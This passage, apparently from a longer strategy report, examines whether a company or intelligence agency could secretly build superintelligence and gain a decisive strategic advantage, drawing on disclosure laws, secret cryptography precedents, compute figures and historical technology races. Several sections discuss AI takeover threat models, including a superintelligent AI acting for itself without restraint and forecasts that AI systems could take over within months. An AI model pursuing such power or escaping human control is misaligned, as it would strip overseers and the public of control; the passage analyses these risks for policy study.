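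Most of these obstacles become serious over a year or more, so a company is unlikely to be able to hide a vastly superior model for that long. It could more easily hide the extent of a speed-up in its research for two or three months. Secrecy is therefore plausible mainly if the intelligence explosion is short.

### What companies must tell governments

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now cover at least some internal use of AI. Kwon and Casper compared them as they stood in January 2026.

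| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but it leaves key terms undefined | Yes, but it leaves key terms undefined | It seems to, with an exemption for systems built and used only for scientific research |
| Regular information | Summary of internal use every quarter | Summary of internal use every quarter | The company's safety framework, with a detailed report when a model goes on the market |
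| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report throughout the model's life |

California protects some employees who report problems, but New York's law has no such protection. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would have let officials request code, data and model weights, but it had no way to enforce those requests for systems that never left the company.

These duties make it harder for a company to legally keep a powerful model secret from governments. The summaries that companies send under the two state laws are confidential, so officials could learn about a model without rivals or the public finding out. If those officials acted, the forecast's fourth premise would fail.

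The timing is less reassuring, because if research ran at twice its normal speed, six months of progress could happen between one quarterly summary and the next. At 16 times, the gap would cover four years of software progress. Neither state law specifies which changes to a model require a new disclosure before the next summary is due. The companies also write the summaries themselves, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify them. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data.

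Stix and colleagues suggested that a company could tell the government about its internal models in return for access to energy and help with security, both of which a leading developer needs. That might work better than a reporting duty alone, because the company would lose these benefits if officials found out it had misled them.

The existing rules have another gap that matters more for this forecast. According to CSET, the early transparency laws do not focus on signs that AI is automating AI research. OpenAI has said that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. Without such a requirement, a regulator could know about a company's powerful internal model, and have read its latest risk summary, but not know that the model had made the company's research ten times as fast.

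## Whether an intelligence agency could be ahead in secret

An intelligence agency could keep an AI programme secret much more easily than a company. It has no customers or investors to impress, and employees who leak can go to prison. But secrecy alone wouldn't put it ahead. Companies have most of the known funding, chips and AI researchers, so anyone who expects an agency to build superintelligence first has to believe it has something outsiders don't know about. The main argument for this is that agencies have been years ahead before, most clearly in cryptography, the design and breaking of codes.

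### Discoveries that stayed secret

Until the 1970s, as far as the public knew, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. Public-key cryptography removed that requirement. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key that decodes it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a practical method, now called RSA, in 1977.

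Staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found both first. James Ellis started from an older American scheme for securing telephone calls, in which the receiver adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. The scheme requires no key from the sender, and the US government promptly classified it, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. In January 1970 Ellis showed that something similar was possible for digital messages, but his version was far too impractical to use.

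His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied a practical version almost four years later. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, has the receiver choose two prime numbers, P and Q, and send out only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number C, smaller than N, and transmits the remainder after dividing C^N by N:

D = C^N mod N

If P is 5 and Q is 7, then N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The receiver knows P and Q, and can recover 2 from 18 with a short calculation. An eavesdropper would have to work out P and Q from N, which is easy for 35 but seemed hopeless for numbers hundreds of digits long. RSA is a slightly more general form of this method.

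In 1974 a third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, devised a technique very similar to Diffie and Hellman's. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. Schneier reports that experts accept GCHQ's account. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis explained that the work stayed secret for so long because, although most scientists want to publish first, cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know as little as possible about it.

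A second case is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for civilian use that an IBM team developed around 1974 with advice from the NSA. Outsiders were suspicious of its S-boxes, the tables it uses to scramble data, because nobody would explain how IBM had chosen them. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the cipher. Some differences come out more often than they would by chance, which reveals parts of the key.

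DES scrambles each block of data in sixteen rounds. The new attack broke an eight-round version in minutes on a personal computer, but the full cipher resisted it far better than it would have with random S-boxes. Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had built in safeguards against this attack from the beginning. As a result, an attacker needs more than a million gigabytes of chosen text. According to the journalist Steven Levy, IBM's researchers had discovered the attack themselves, and the NSA, which apparently already knew of it, asked them to keep it secret.

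| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Lead | Public learned of the secret work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years | 1997 |
| A practical method using primes | November 1973 | 1977 | About 3.5 years | 1997 |
| Key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |

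Each of the four leads ended without a leak, when outsiders independently made the same discovery. The public learned of each lead only years after it was over, which is the best historical evidence for the agency version of the forecast.

But GCHQ gained little from its lead. In December 1977, when RSA was already public, Ellis wrote that non-secret encryption had reached the point where people were considering it for possible applications. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* raises the question of whether people make discoveries faster, and understand and use them better, in secret or in the open. Open research clearly made better use of public-key cryptography. A secret lead in AI would compound only if the agency used its discoveries quickly.

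These cases are also a selected sample. We hear about a secret lead only when somebody discloses it, so leads that never ended are missing, as are secret projects that got nowhere. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. The little evidence from later years suggests shorter leads. In 1995 the NSA corrected a flaw in SHA, a standard algorithm for checking that data is unaltered, without saying what the flaw was. Academics published an attack on the original version three years later. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a $79.7 million research programme that included work on a quantum computer for breaking codes. The Washington Post reported on the documents in 2014 and concluded that the agency seemed no closer to success than outside scientists.

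### The Manhattan Project

Training a frontier model takes far more equipment than Cocks needed, so the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a closer precedent for a secret AI programme. The US government had spent about $2 billion on it by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

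The Manhattan Project stayed largely secret from the American public, Germany and Japan, but the Soviet Union had several sources inside it. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass passed on information from the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs. In August 1949, about four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

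Soviet scientists also drew conclusions from the secrecy itself. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in American and British journals. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. If well-known AI researchers left their companies in large numbers and said nothing about their new jobs, rival governments would probably suspect a secret government programme.

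GCHQ could hide its discoveries for decades because they needed only a few people and no special equipment. The Manhattan Project needed huge factories, but it had no commercial rivals, and the government could recruit a large share of the relevant physicists. In both cases, most of the people capable of the work were inside the secret programme, whereas most of the people capable of building advanced AI work for companies, which also have the data centres. An agency starting a secret programme today would have to compete with those companies for people and chips, or take the companies over.

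### Chips, electricity and researchers

No intelligence agency publishes the number of AI chips it owns, but some related figures are public.

| Input | Secret side of the US government | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $106.3 billion for all intelligence work in fiscal 2024 | $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in a year |
| Chips | More than 40,000 in El Capitan, a supercomputer for nuclear weapons research | More than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra's training run |
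| Electricity | 65 megawatts at the NSA's data centre in Utah | Roughly 150 to 200 megawatts for those chips |
| Pay | Under about $200,000 for most civil servants | Around $350,000 for early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic |

The intelligence budget also pays for satellites, spies and everything else. The investment figure, from Stanford HAI, leaves out what Google spends from its own profits. El Capitan's chips are older than Astra's and serve a different purpose. The figure for Astra's electricity is based on an assumed draw of 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking.

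An agency could afford one training run of that size. At $35,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion, about a third of the NSA's 2013 budget, which was $10.8 billion according to the leaked documents. Congress has paid for secret programmes of that size before, such as spy satellites. But a developer also needs compute for experiments before the final run, and it has to buy newer chips every year or two. To get ahead and stay there, an agency would need to spend roughly as fast as a frontier developer does.

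Alternatively, the agency could have better methods, perhaps through a discovery as far ahead of its time as Cocks's was. In public research, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls roughly threefold a year, so we can calculate how large a lead in methods the agency would need.

| Agency's compute, compared with the leader's | Efficiency gain needed to draw level | Years of public progress |
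|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 times | 2.1 |
| One thirtieth | 30 times | 3.1 |
| One hundredth | 100 times | 4.2 |

Cocks was three and a half years ahead at GCHQ, and in principle a lead like that could make up for having a thirtieth of the compute. A secret agency lead is therefore less implausible than a comparison of budgets suggests. But AI researchers find most of their improvements by running experiments, and an agency with so much less compute can run far fewer. Cocks could check his method with pencil and paper, whereas a new training method needs testing on large models because it might work very well on a small model and fail on a large one.

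In 1970 few people outside governments studied cryptography seriously, so an idea could remain undiscovered outside them for years. Thousands of well-paid people, helped by AI agents, now look for ways to train better models. The NSA claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and some of them could no doubt do excellent AI research. But it would be surprising if they stayed several years ahead in a field with so many other researchers.

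An agency could quickly get close to the leading companies by stealing their code, but to pass them it would still need its own research or much more compute.

### What a hidden programme would leave behind

The foundry in Taiwan and the companies that design AI chips sell millions of processors a year, so 100,000 would be a small share. An agency could buy them through contractors, or rent computers in commercial data centres under another name. It would therefore be hard to detect a single large training run from chip sales alone.

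Other signs would be harder to hide. The data centre would be as visible as a company's. Engineers who can keep a very large cluster running are scarce, so their former colleagues would notice if dozens of them disappeared into government work. The agency would also have to replace its chips regularly, giving suppliers and auditors repeated chances to notice. A government can order all these people to keep quiet, but doing so would let more people know there is a secret.

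How much we should conclude from the lack of such signs depends on the size of the programme. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that an agency has a certain kind of AI programme, and then learns that nobody has found any trace of it. If we apply Bayes' rule with invented detection rates, that probability should fall as follows.

| Kind of programme | Chance that outsiders would have noticed | Remaining chance that it exists |
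|---|---|---|
| A few people with an unpublished idea | 10% | 4.5% |
| One hidden training run on Astra's scale | 60% | 2.1% |
| A programme as large as a leading developer's | 95% | 0.3% |

The lack of evidence for a secret programme is therefore a strong reason to doubt that one as large as OpenAI exists, but almost no reason to doubt that a small group with a clever idea does. However, the small group is the least likely to build superintelligence unless it can get a lot of compute later.

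### Agencies as customers

Agencies' known purchases are better evidence of whether they are ahead than speculation about what they might be hiding. Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies in 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. That June Anthropic announced versions of Claude for classified work, and in July the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

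An agency with a much better model would have little need for these products. It might still buy some as cover, or because it restricts its best system to a few projects. Parts of a government also hide things from each other, so the Pentagon's purchases are only indirect evidence about the NSA. But several agencies buy the same commercial models, as one would expect if none of them had anything better.

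The shortage of classified computing may also ease. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in data centres for US government customers, including for top-secret work. This would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, enough for more than half a million chips of the kind described above. An agency could use part of it to train models as well as run them. For now, though, the investment mainly gives agencies better access to models that companies have built.

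### The unpublished discoveries of 2026

The clearest recent case of secret technical knowledge began in companies. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The previous deadlines for the most important systems were 2030 and 2031.

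Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in algorithms while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers Anthropic published in November. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

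VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the companies and the Trump administration had been holding private talks for months, since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work.

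Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, adds that all three companies paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was considering further rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and would give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause.

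Once part of the story was public, the rest came out quickly, with The Information, The New York Times, Axios and Reuters each adding a piece within about a week (Constantin 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). A government and three companies can evidently keep a discovery quiet for several months, long enough to matter in a fast intelligence explosion. Keeping it quiet for years would be much harder with so many companies involved.

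Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, says that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The reported request for a pause fits either possibility, since the agency would want time to protect its own systems if the discoveries surprised it, and would want to keep using the weaknesses if it had secretly done so for years.

There is one small hint that the NSA knew of a weakness in P-256, a type of encryption that much of the internet uses. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that researchers had broken P-256, at least in the cryptographers' sense of "broken". The NSA dropped P-256 from its list for protecting classified information in 2015 and told agencies to use a larger version. Some cryptographers wondered at the time whether it knew of a flaw, as they had once wondered about the S-boxes. But a larger version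 is a sensible precaution anyway, and nobody has publicly confirmed which algorithms the new discoveries affect.

Even if the NSA had known for years, that would show a lead in cryptography, its oldest speciality, not in AI. An agency with models as strong as Anthropic's or OpenAI's could use them to search for the same weaknesses, so it would gain less from seeing the companies' findings first. The reported rules make most sense if officials expect the companies' models to find things the agency's own staff and computers would miss.

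### A company's model under government control

A government could also get a leading AI programme by taking control of an existing one. VandeHei reports that this has begun in a limited way. He says the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

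An agency with this kind of access would see the best models before customers did, and might be able to use them. But the company would still train them, employ the researchers and own the chips. Outsiders would have trouble distinguishing this arrangement from a secret government programme that built its own models, and a report that "the government has something secret and powerful" could refer to either.

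In 2024 several people proposed or predicted much closer government control. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. It proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority access to supplies. The original Manhattan Project also used contractors, such as DuPont and Union Carbide, to build or run many of its factories.

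In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a more complete takeover, with a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could safely handle superintelligence. He expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" under government supervision as models became more powerful and foreign spies more active, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. The government had no such project by December 2026, but his forecast runs to 2028.

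For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultants Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed security specialists, intelligence professionals and people who build data centres. They concluded that existing data centres were badly exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage. One attack they described would cost about $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. They also warned that a secure project would need strong checks on whoever controlled it. If they are right about security, a government that nationalised today's laboratories would take over their weaknesses too.

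A merger would speed up software progress and remove domestic rivals, which neither secrecy nor a first look can do. Suppose three equal companies combined, giving the merged project three times the researchers and compute of each. With λ at 0.8, its software would at first improve about 2.4 times as fast as one company's had. The project would meet the forecast's first premise almost automatically, at least within one country, and its lead over foreign developers would probably grow.

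Real mergers are less efficient. The three companies use different code and chips, and their staffs would spend months learning to work together. Some researchers would leave, particularly those who oppose military work. Many others are foreign citizens who might not get clearances. According to Reuters, the NSA's proposed cryptography rules raise the same problem, because they could force companies to seek exemptions or keep foreign experts away from important research. But losing staff will matter less if AI does most of the research by the time of a takeover.

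Critics also doubt that a national project would make the country safer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states would act against an American attempt to dominate them with AI, possibly by sabotaging it. They point out that a project of that size would be easy to see. *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, published in 2024 by the research group Forethought, argues that a single project would end racing between Western companies but would also remove the competitors that now limit any one company's power within the country. Supporters reply that the race with China exists whatever the United States calls its programme, and that private companies can't defend themselves against a determined foreign state.

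The security argument for a government project seems strongest on the theft of model weights, because a government can demand protections that companies find too slow or expensive. But, as with the Manhattan Project, foreign governments would know about a secret project as large as the proposals imply, even if they didn't know how well it was going, and would try hard to get people inside it.

### How much control governments have taken

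On 4 October 2026, Donald Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, his appointment might look like the start of a secret programme. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton.

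The task force's public work so far is mostly about supervision. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems, and has commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its work also builds on a voluntary accord that company leaders signed in September, although Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

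Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

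The dispute might push the Pentagon to build a model it fully controls, since the government treated Anthropic's influence over Claude as a threat. So far, it has mainly shown how much the military depends on companies for frontier AI. If the Pentagon had an equally good model of its own, it could simply have stopped using Claude. The dispute also didn't end Anthropic's cooperation with the government, as the company was reporting cryptographic weaknesses to the NSA in the same year.

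Congress is considering more formal powers. In December 2026 the newsletter Transformer compared three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law. They would give officials a veto and much better information, but no laboratory to run. The evaluators would matter most for the forecast because they could notice an internal speed-up before a release.

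China's government has tighter control over its developers. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and companies must register AI services before offering them to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to AsiaOne, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, exempting work already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

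These powers would help China's government to take over a project quickly, but the country's best developers have published methods and given away model weights, which helps foreign rivals and doesn't fit a secret state programme. Even the American agencies that accused them of distillation did not allege that Beijing had directed it. A hidden programme in China would also have to share a limited supply of chips with those companies.

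Pooling that supply could make a large difference. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, from incomplete data, that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. If five American developers split their country's share equally, each would also have about 15%, so a Chinese state project that took every chip in the country could match any one of them in compute. It could not do this quietly, because Chinese companies would have to stop training new models and cut back service. A project that took only a fifth of China's chips would be much easier to hide, but it would have about a fifth as much compute as each American developer.

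## Whether the leader could deploy before its rivals

The first organisation to build superintelligence might not be the first to use it. A careful company could finish its system in March and test it until July, while a less careful rival finished in May and started using its own the same week. Even a company that used its system first might gain no lasting advantage. It could earn a fortune from new drugs, but its rivals could have equally good systems by the autumn.

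The forecast's fifth premise requires only that the organisation uses its system before anyone else has a comparable one. People worry about this mostly because of what the organisation could do next. Bostrom calls the worst case a decisive strategic advantage. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to his book, quotes his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". An organisation with that advantage could use it to stop every rival from catching up and to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democratic world government.

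KatjaGrace notes that extremely capable AI does not by itself give anyone this advantage. If a developer sold its system to thousands of organisations, the copies together might be more capable than the rest of humanity, but they would work for thousands of owners.

### The lead and the climb

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the leader's lead with the time AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. If that transition takes days, he thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would be close enough to undergo it at the same time. If it takes decades, several projects will almost certainly undergo it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

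The table applies this to a leader three months ahead, on the assumptions that superintelligence is about a thousand times as capable as a human-level system (ten doublings) and that both projects' capabilities double at the same steady pace.

| Length of the climb | Where the follower is when the leader finishes | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Still 11 weeks from starting the climb | More than 1,000 times |
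| Six months | Halfway up | 32 times |
| Five years | Three months from the top | 1.4 times |

In all three cases, the leader is the only one with superintelligence for three months. If it took two weeks to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, its rivals spend most of those three months without even a human-level system. If it took five years, they have systems nearly as good as the leader's and have had years to prepare.

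Assuming a steady pace may understate the leader's advantage. Bostrom gives the example of two projects that each take a year to climb to superintelligence, with one starting six months ahead. Each takes nine months to reach the crossover point, where the AI itself starts to drive most of its further improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower does not reach the crossover point until month 15. The leader could therefore gain a decisive advantage even though the two climbs overlap for six months.

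Recent forecasts mostly put the length of the climb to superintelligence between Bostrom's extremes. *AI 2027* described going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the climb would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The best public model leads by three months at most. With that lead and a climb of a year and a half, by the time the leader reached superintelligence it would be about three times as capable as the follower. If the climb took the 28 months that Metaculus forecasters expect between weak AGI and superintelligence, the leader would be about twice as capable.

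Some forecasters have since come to expect faster progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was for years the best-known defender of the view that progress would be slow. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Being three times as capable would probably not be enough. In a contribution to KatjaGrace's guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Frontier developers now have much more money. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the proceeds of Anthropic's stock market listing in November at $81 billion. By Christiano's arithmetic, a company that spent that much in a year would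 need to become only about 120 times as productive, which is still far more than three times.

One reader objected that a project would not have to outproduce the world if it could overpower a few armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that a company is better suited to production than to war, and that governments would probably confiscate a dominant firm's assets before it could take theirs. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them.

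### Earlier technology races

Bostrom collected dates from earlier races between states to see how large leads usually are. These are five of the technologies he included.

| Technology | First state | Second state | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
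| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | Less than a month |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Since late 2024, leads in AI have been two to three and a half months, near the short end of this range. All of the lags, except perhaps the one in human spaceflight, would be long enough for a two-week climb, but none would be long enough for a climb of several decades.

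The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for just over four years, its longest on any weapon that might have been decisive. It did not use the monopoly to stop other countries from building bombs, though the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching an attack on the Soviet Union. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have ended the monopoly and put nuclear technology under the control of an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted.

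The United States might not have been able to win such a war. In 1947 it had only about a dozen bombs, and the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. People still disagree about whether the nuclear monopoly was a decisive advantage. Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, argued that a similar gap in AI would be worth more. He noted that the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. If an intelligence explosion greatly sped up progress, he thought, gaps like these would let the leading power secure a monopoly while spending far less money and losing far fewer lives.

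Bostrom gives several reasons why people might not use even a real advantage. Governments are usually unwilling to risk everything on one gamble, and they can't be sure how a war would end. Conspirators who seize power must also worry that members of their own group will take it from them. He thinks a superintelligent AI acting for itself would be less likely to hold back, because it might understand the situation better and would have no fellow conspirators to fear. The history of the bomb is therefore less reassuring about a superintelligence acting on its own than about one under human control.

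### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improves gradually. Many people had concluded the opposite from arguments like Christiano's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

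He argued from military history that at several times in the last 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months would be worth as much as those 30 years.

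Kokotajlo's critics replied that no single project could do more research than the rest of the world combined. He answered that it wouldn't need to. A project that kept its own discoveries secret could still use everything the others published, so it would always know more than any of them. He also expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because spying depends on people working their way into organisations. Rich investors, a parent company or a government could fund the project for several years without sales.

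Christiano objected to the last step, arguing that in an economy growing that fast, a project that refused to sell its technology would soon have much less money than projects that sold theirs. Kokotajlo largely accepted this. Wei Dai suggested that the project could sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked, which is roughly what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do now.

In January 2021 Kokotajlo reviewed his essay, said it contained a big mistake, and withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead measured in secret discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has made 300 discoveries that nobody else knows about, and the rest of the field makes 100 a year. The others need three years to catch up. If the whole field then becomes ten times as fast, they need less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 secret discoveries to stay three years ahead. The leader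 can therefore accumulate more secret discoveries while its lead in time shrinks.

How much the lead shrinks depends on who does the research. When research speeds up everywhere, a leader that makes nearly all its own discoveries accumulates secrets faster, so it can stay just as far ahead in time. If the leader gets most of its ideas from public research, it can't keep the same lead, because its rivals get those ideas as well.

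Two of Kokotajlo's points still hold up, and he stood by both. The lead needed for a decisive advantage gets shorter as progress gets faster, and leads of several months are common. Christiano, one of his critics, agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could happen more quickly if progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do the same.

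The mistake matters less for AI in 2026 than for the economy Kokotajlo imagined. Frontier developers publish little about their methods, so each relies more on its own work for progress, and its lead doesn't necessarily shrink as research speeds up. But a three-month lead is slightly too short even for the most extreme case he considered, in which progress is 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

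### Between finishing a system and using it

Testing could use up a lead of that size. OpenAI spent six months preparing GPT-4 for release, and no model since late 2024 has led for that long. What matters is the difference between the leader's preparation time and its rival's:

head start in use = lead + rival's preparation time − leader's preparation time

If a company finishes its system three months before a rival but takes four months to prepare it for use, while the rival takes one, they start using their systems at the same time. A self-improving company could avoid some of this delay by using its system for research before it was ready for customers. It would then rely on a system it had barely tested to build the next one.

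The other delays depend on how the leader tries to turn its system into power. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2026) suggests asking, for any proposed route, who could take it, what materials it needs, how long it would take and what could stop it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but a cyberattack needs only computers. If a superintelligence could break into its rivals' data centres and ruin their training runs, a three-month lead would be more than enough. If it had to design new weapons and build factories to make them, a rival three months behind would have its own superintelligence long before the first factory opened.

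A company would face more of these delays than a government. It has no army, its staff and customers can refuse to cooperate, and the state can take control of it. A secret government programme already works for people who command soldiers and can keep courts and journalists away for a while. This premise is therefore more plausible for an agency than for a company, although an agency is much less likely to be first.

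Regulation could delay every company in a country without changing which of them is ahead. If each one has to wait two months for approval, the leader keeps its lead over the others at home but loses ground to developers abroad. A rule that covers only public releases would not cause even that loss, because the companies could keep using their models for research.

### Sabotage and threats

Rival states might try to stop the leader before it finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to build superintelligence alone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

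Rivals could spy on the leading project, then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack its computers and power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI projects are so easy to damage that states can already threaten each other in this way, and that the threat alone might deter any state from trying to dominate the others with AI. The paper suggests making this deterrence more stable by building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on how each side would respond.

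The Harrises described a cheap attack on a data centre, which supports the claim that AI projects are easy to damage. The attack could cause a six-month delay, longer than any company's lead since the start of 2025, so one successful attack could change who finishes first.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. A state would have trouble telling when a rival's AI project had become dangerous enough to justify sabotage, whereas a nuclear attack is obvious. It also couldn't be confident that sabotage would succeed, because the leader could keep copies of its model in several places and resume the work elsewhere. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, so a rival might hesitate until it was too late.

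How well deterrence works also depends on how long the intelligence explosion takes. Foreign spies would have a good chance of noticing one that took a year and a half, and their government would have time to respond, but they would have almost no chance if it took two weeks. The threat of attack might even backfire by giving the leader a reason to hide its progress and use its system as soon as it could.

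### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

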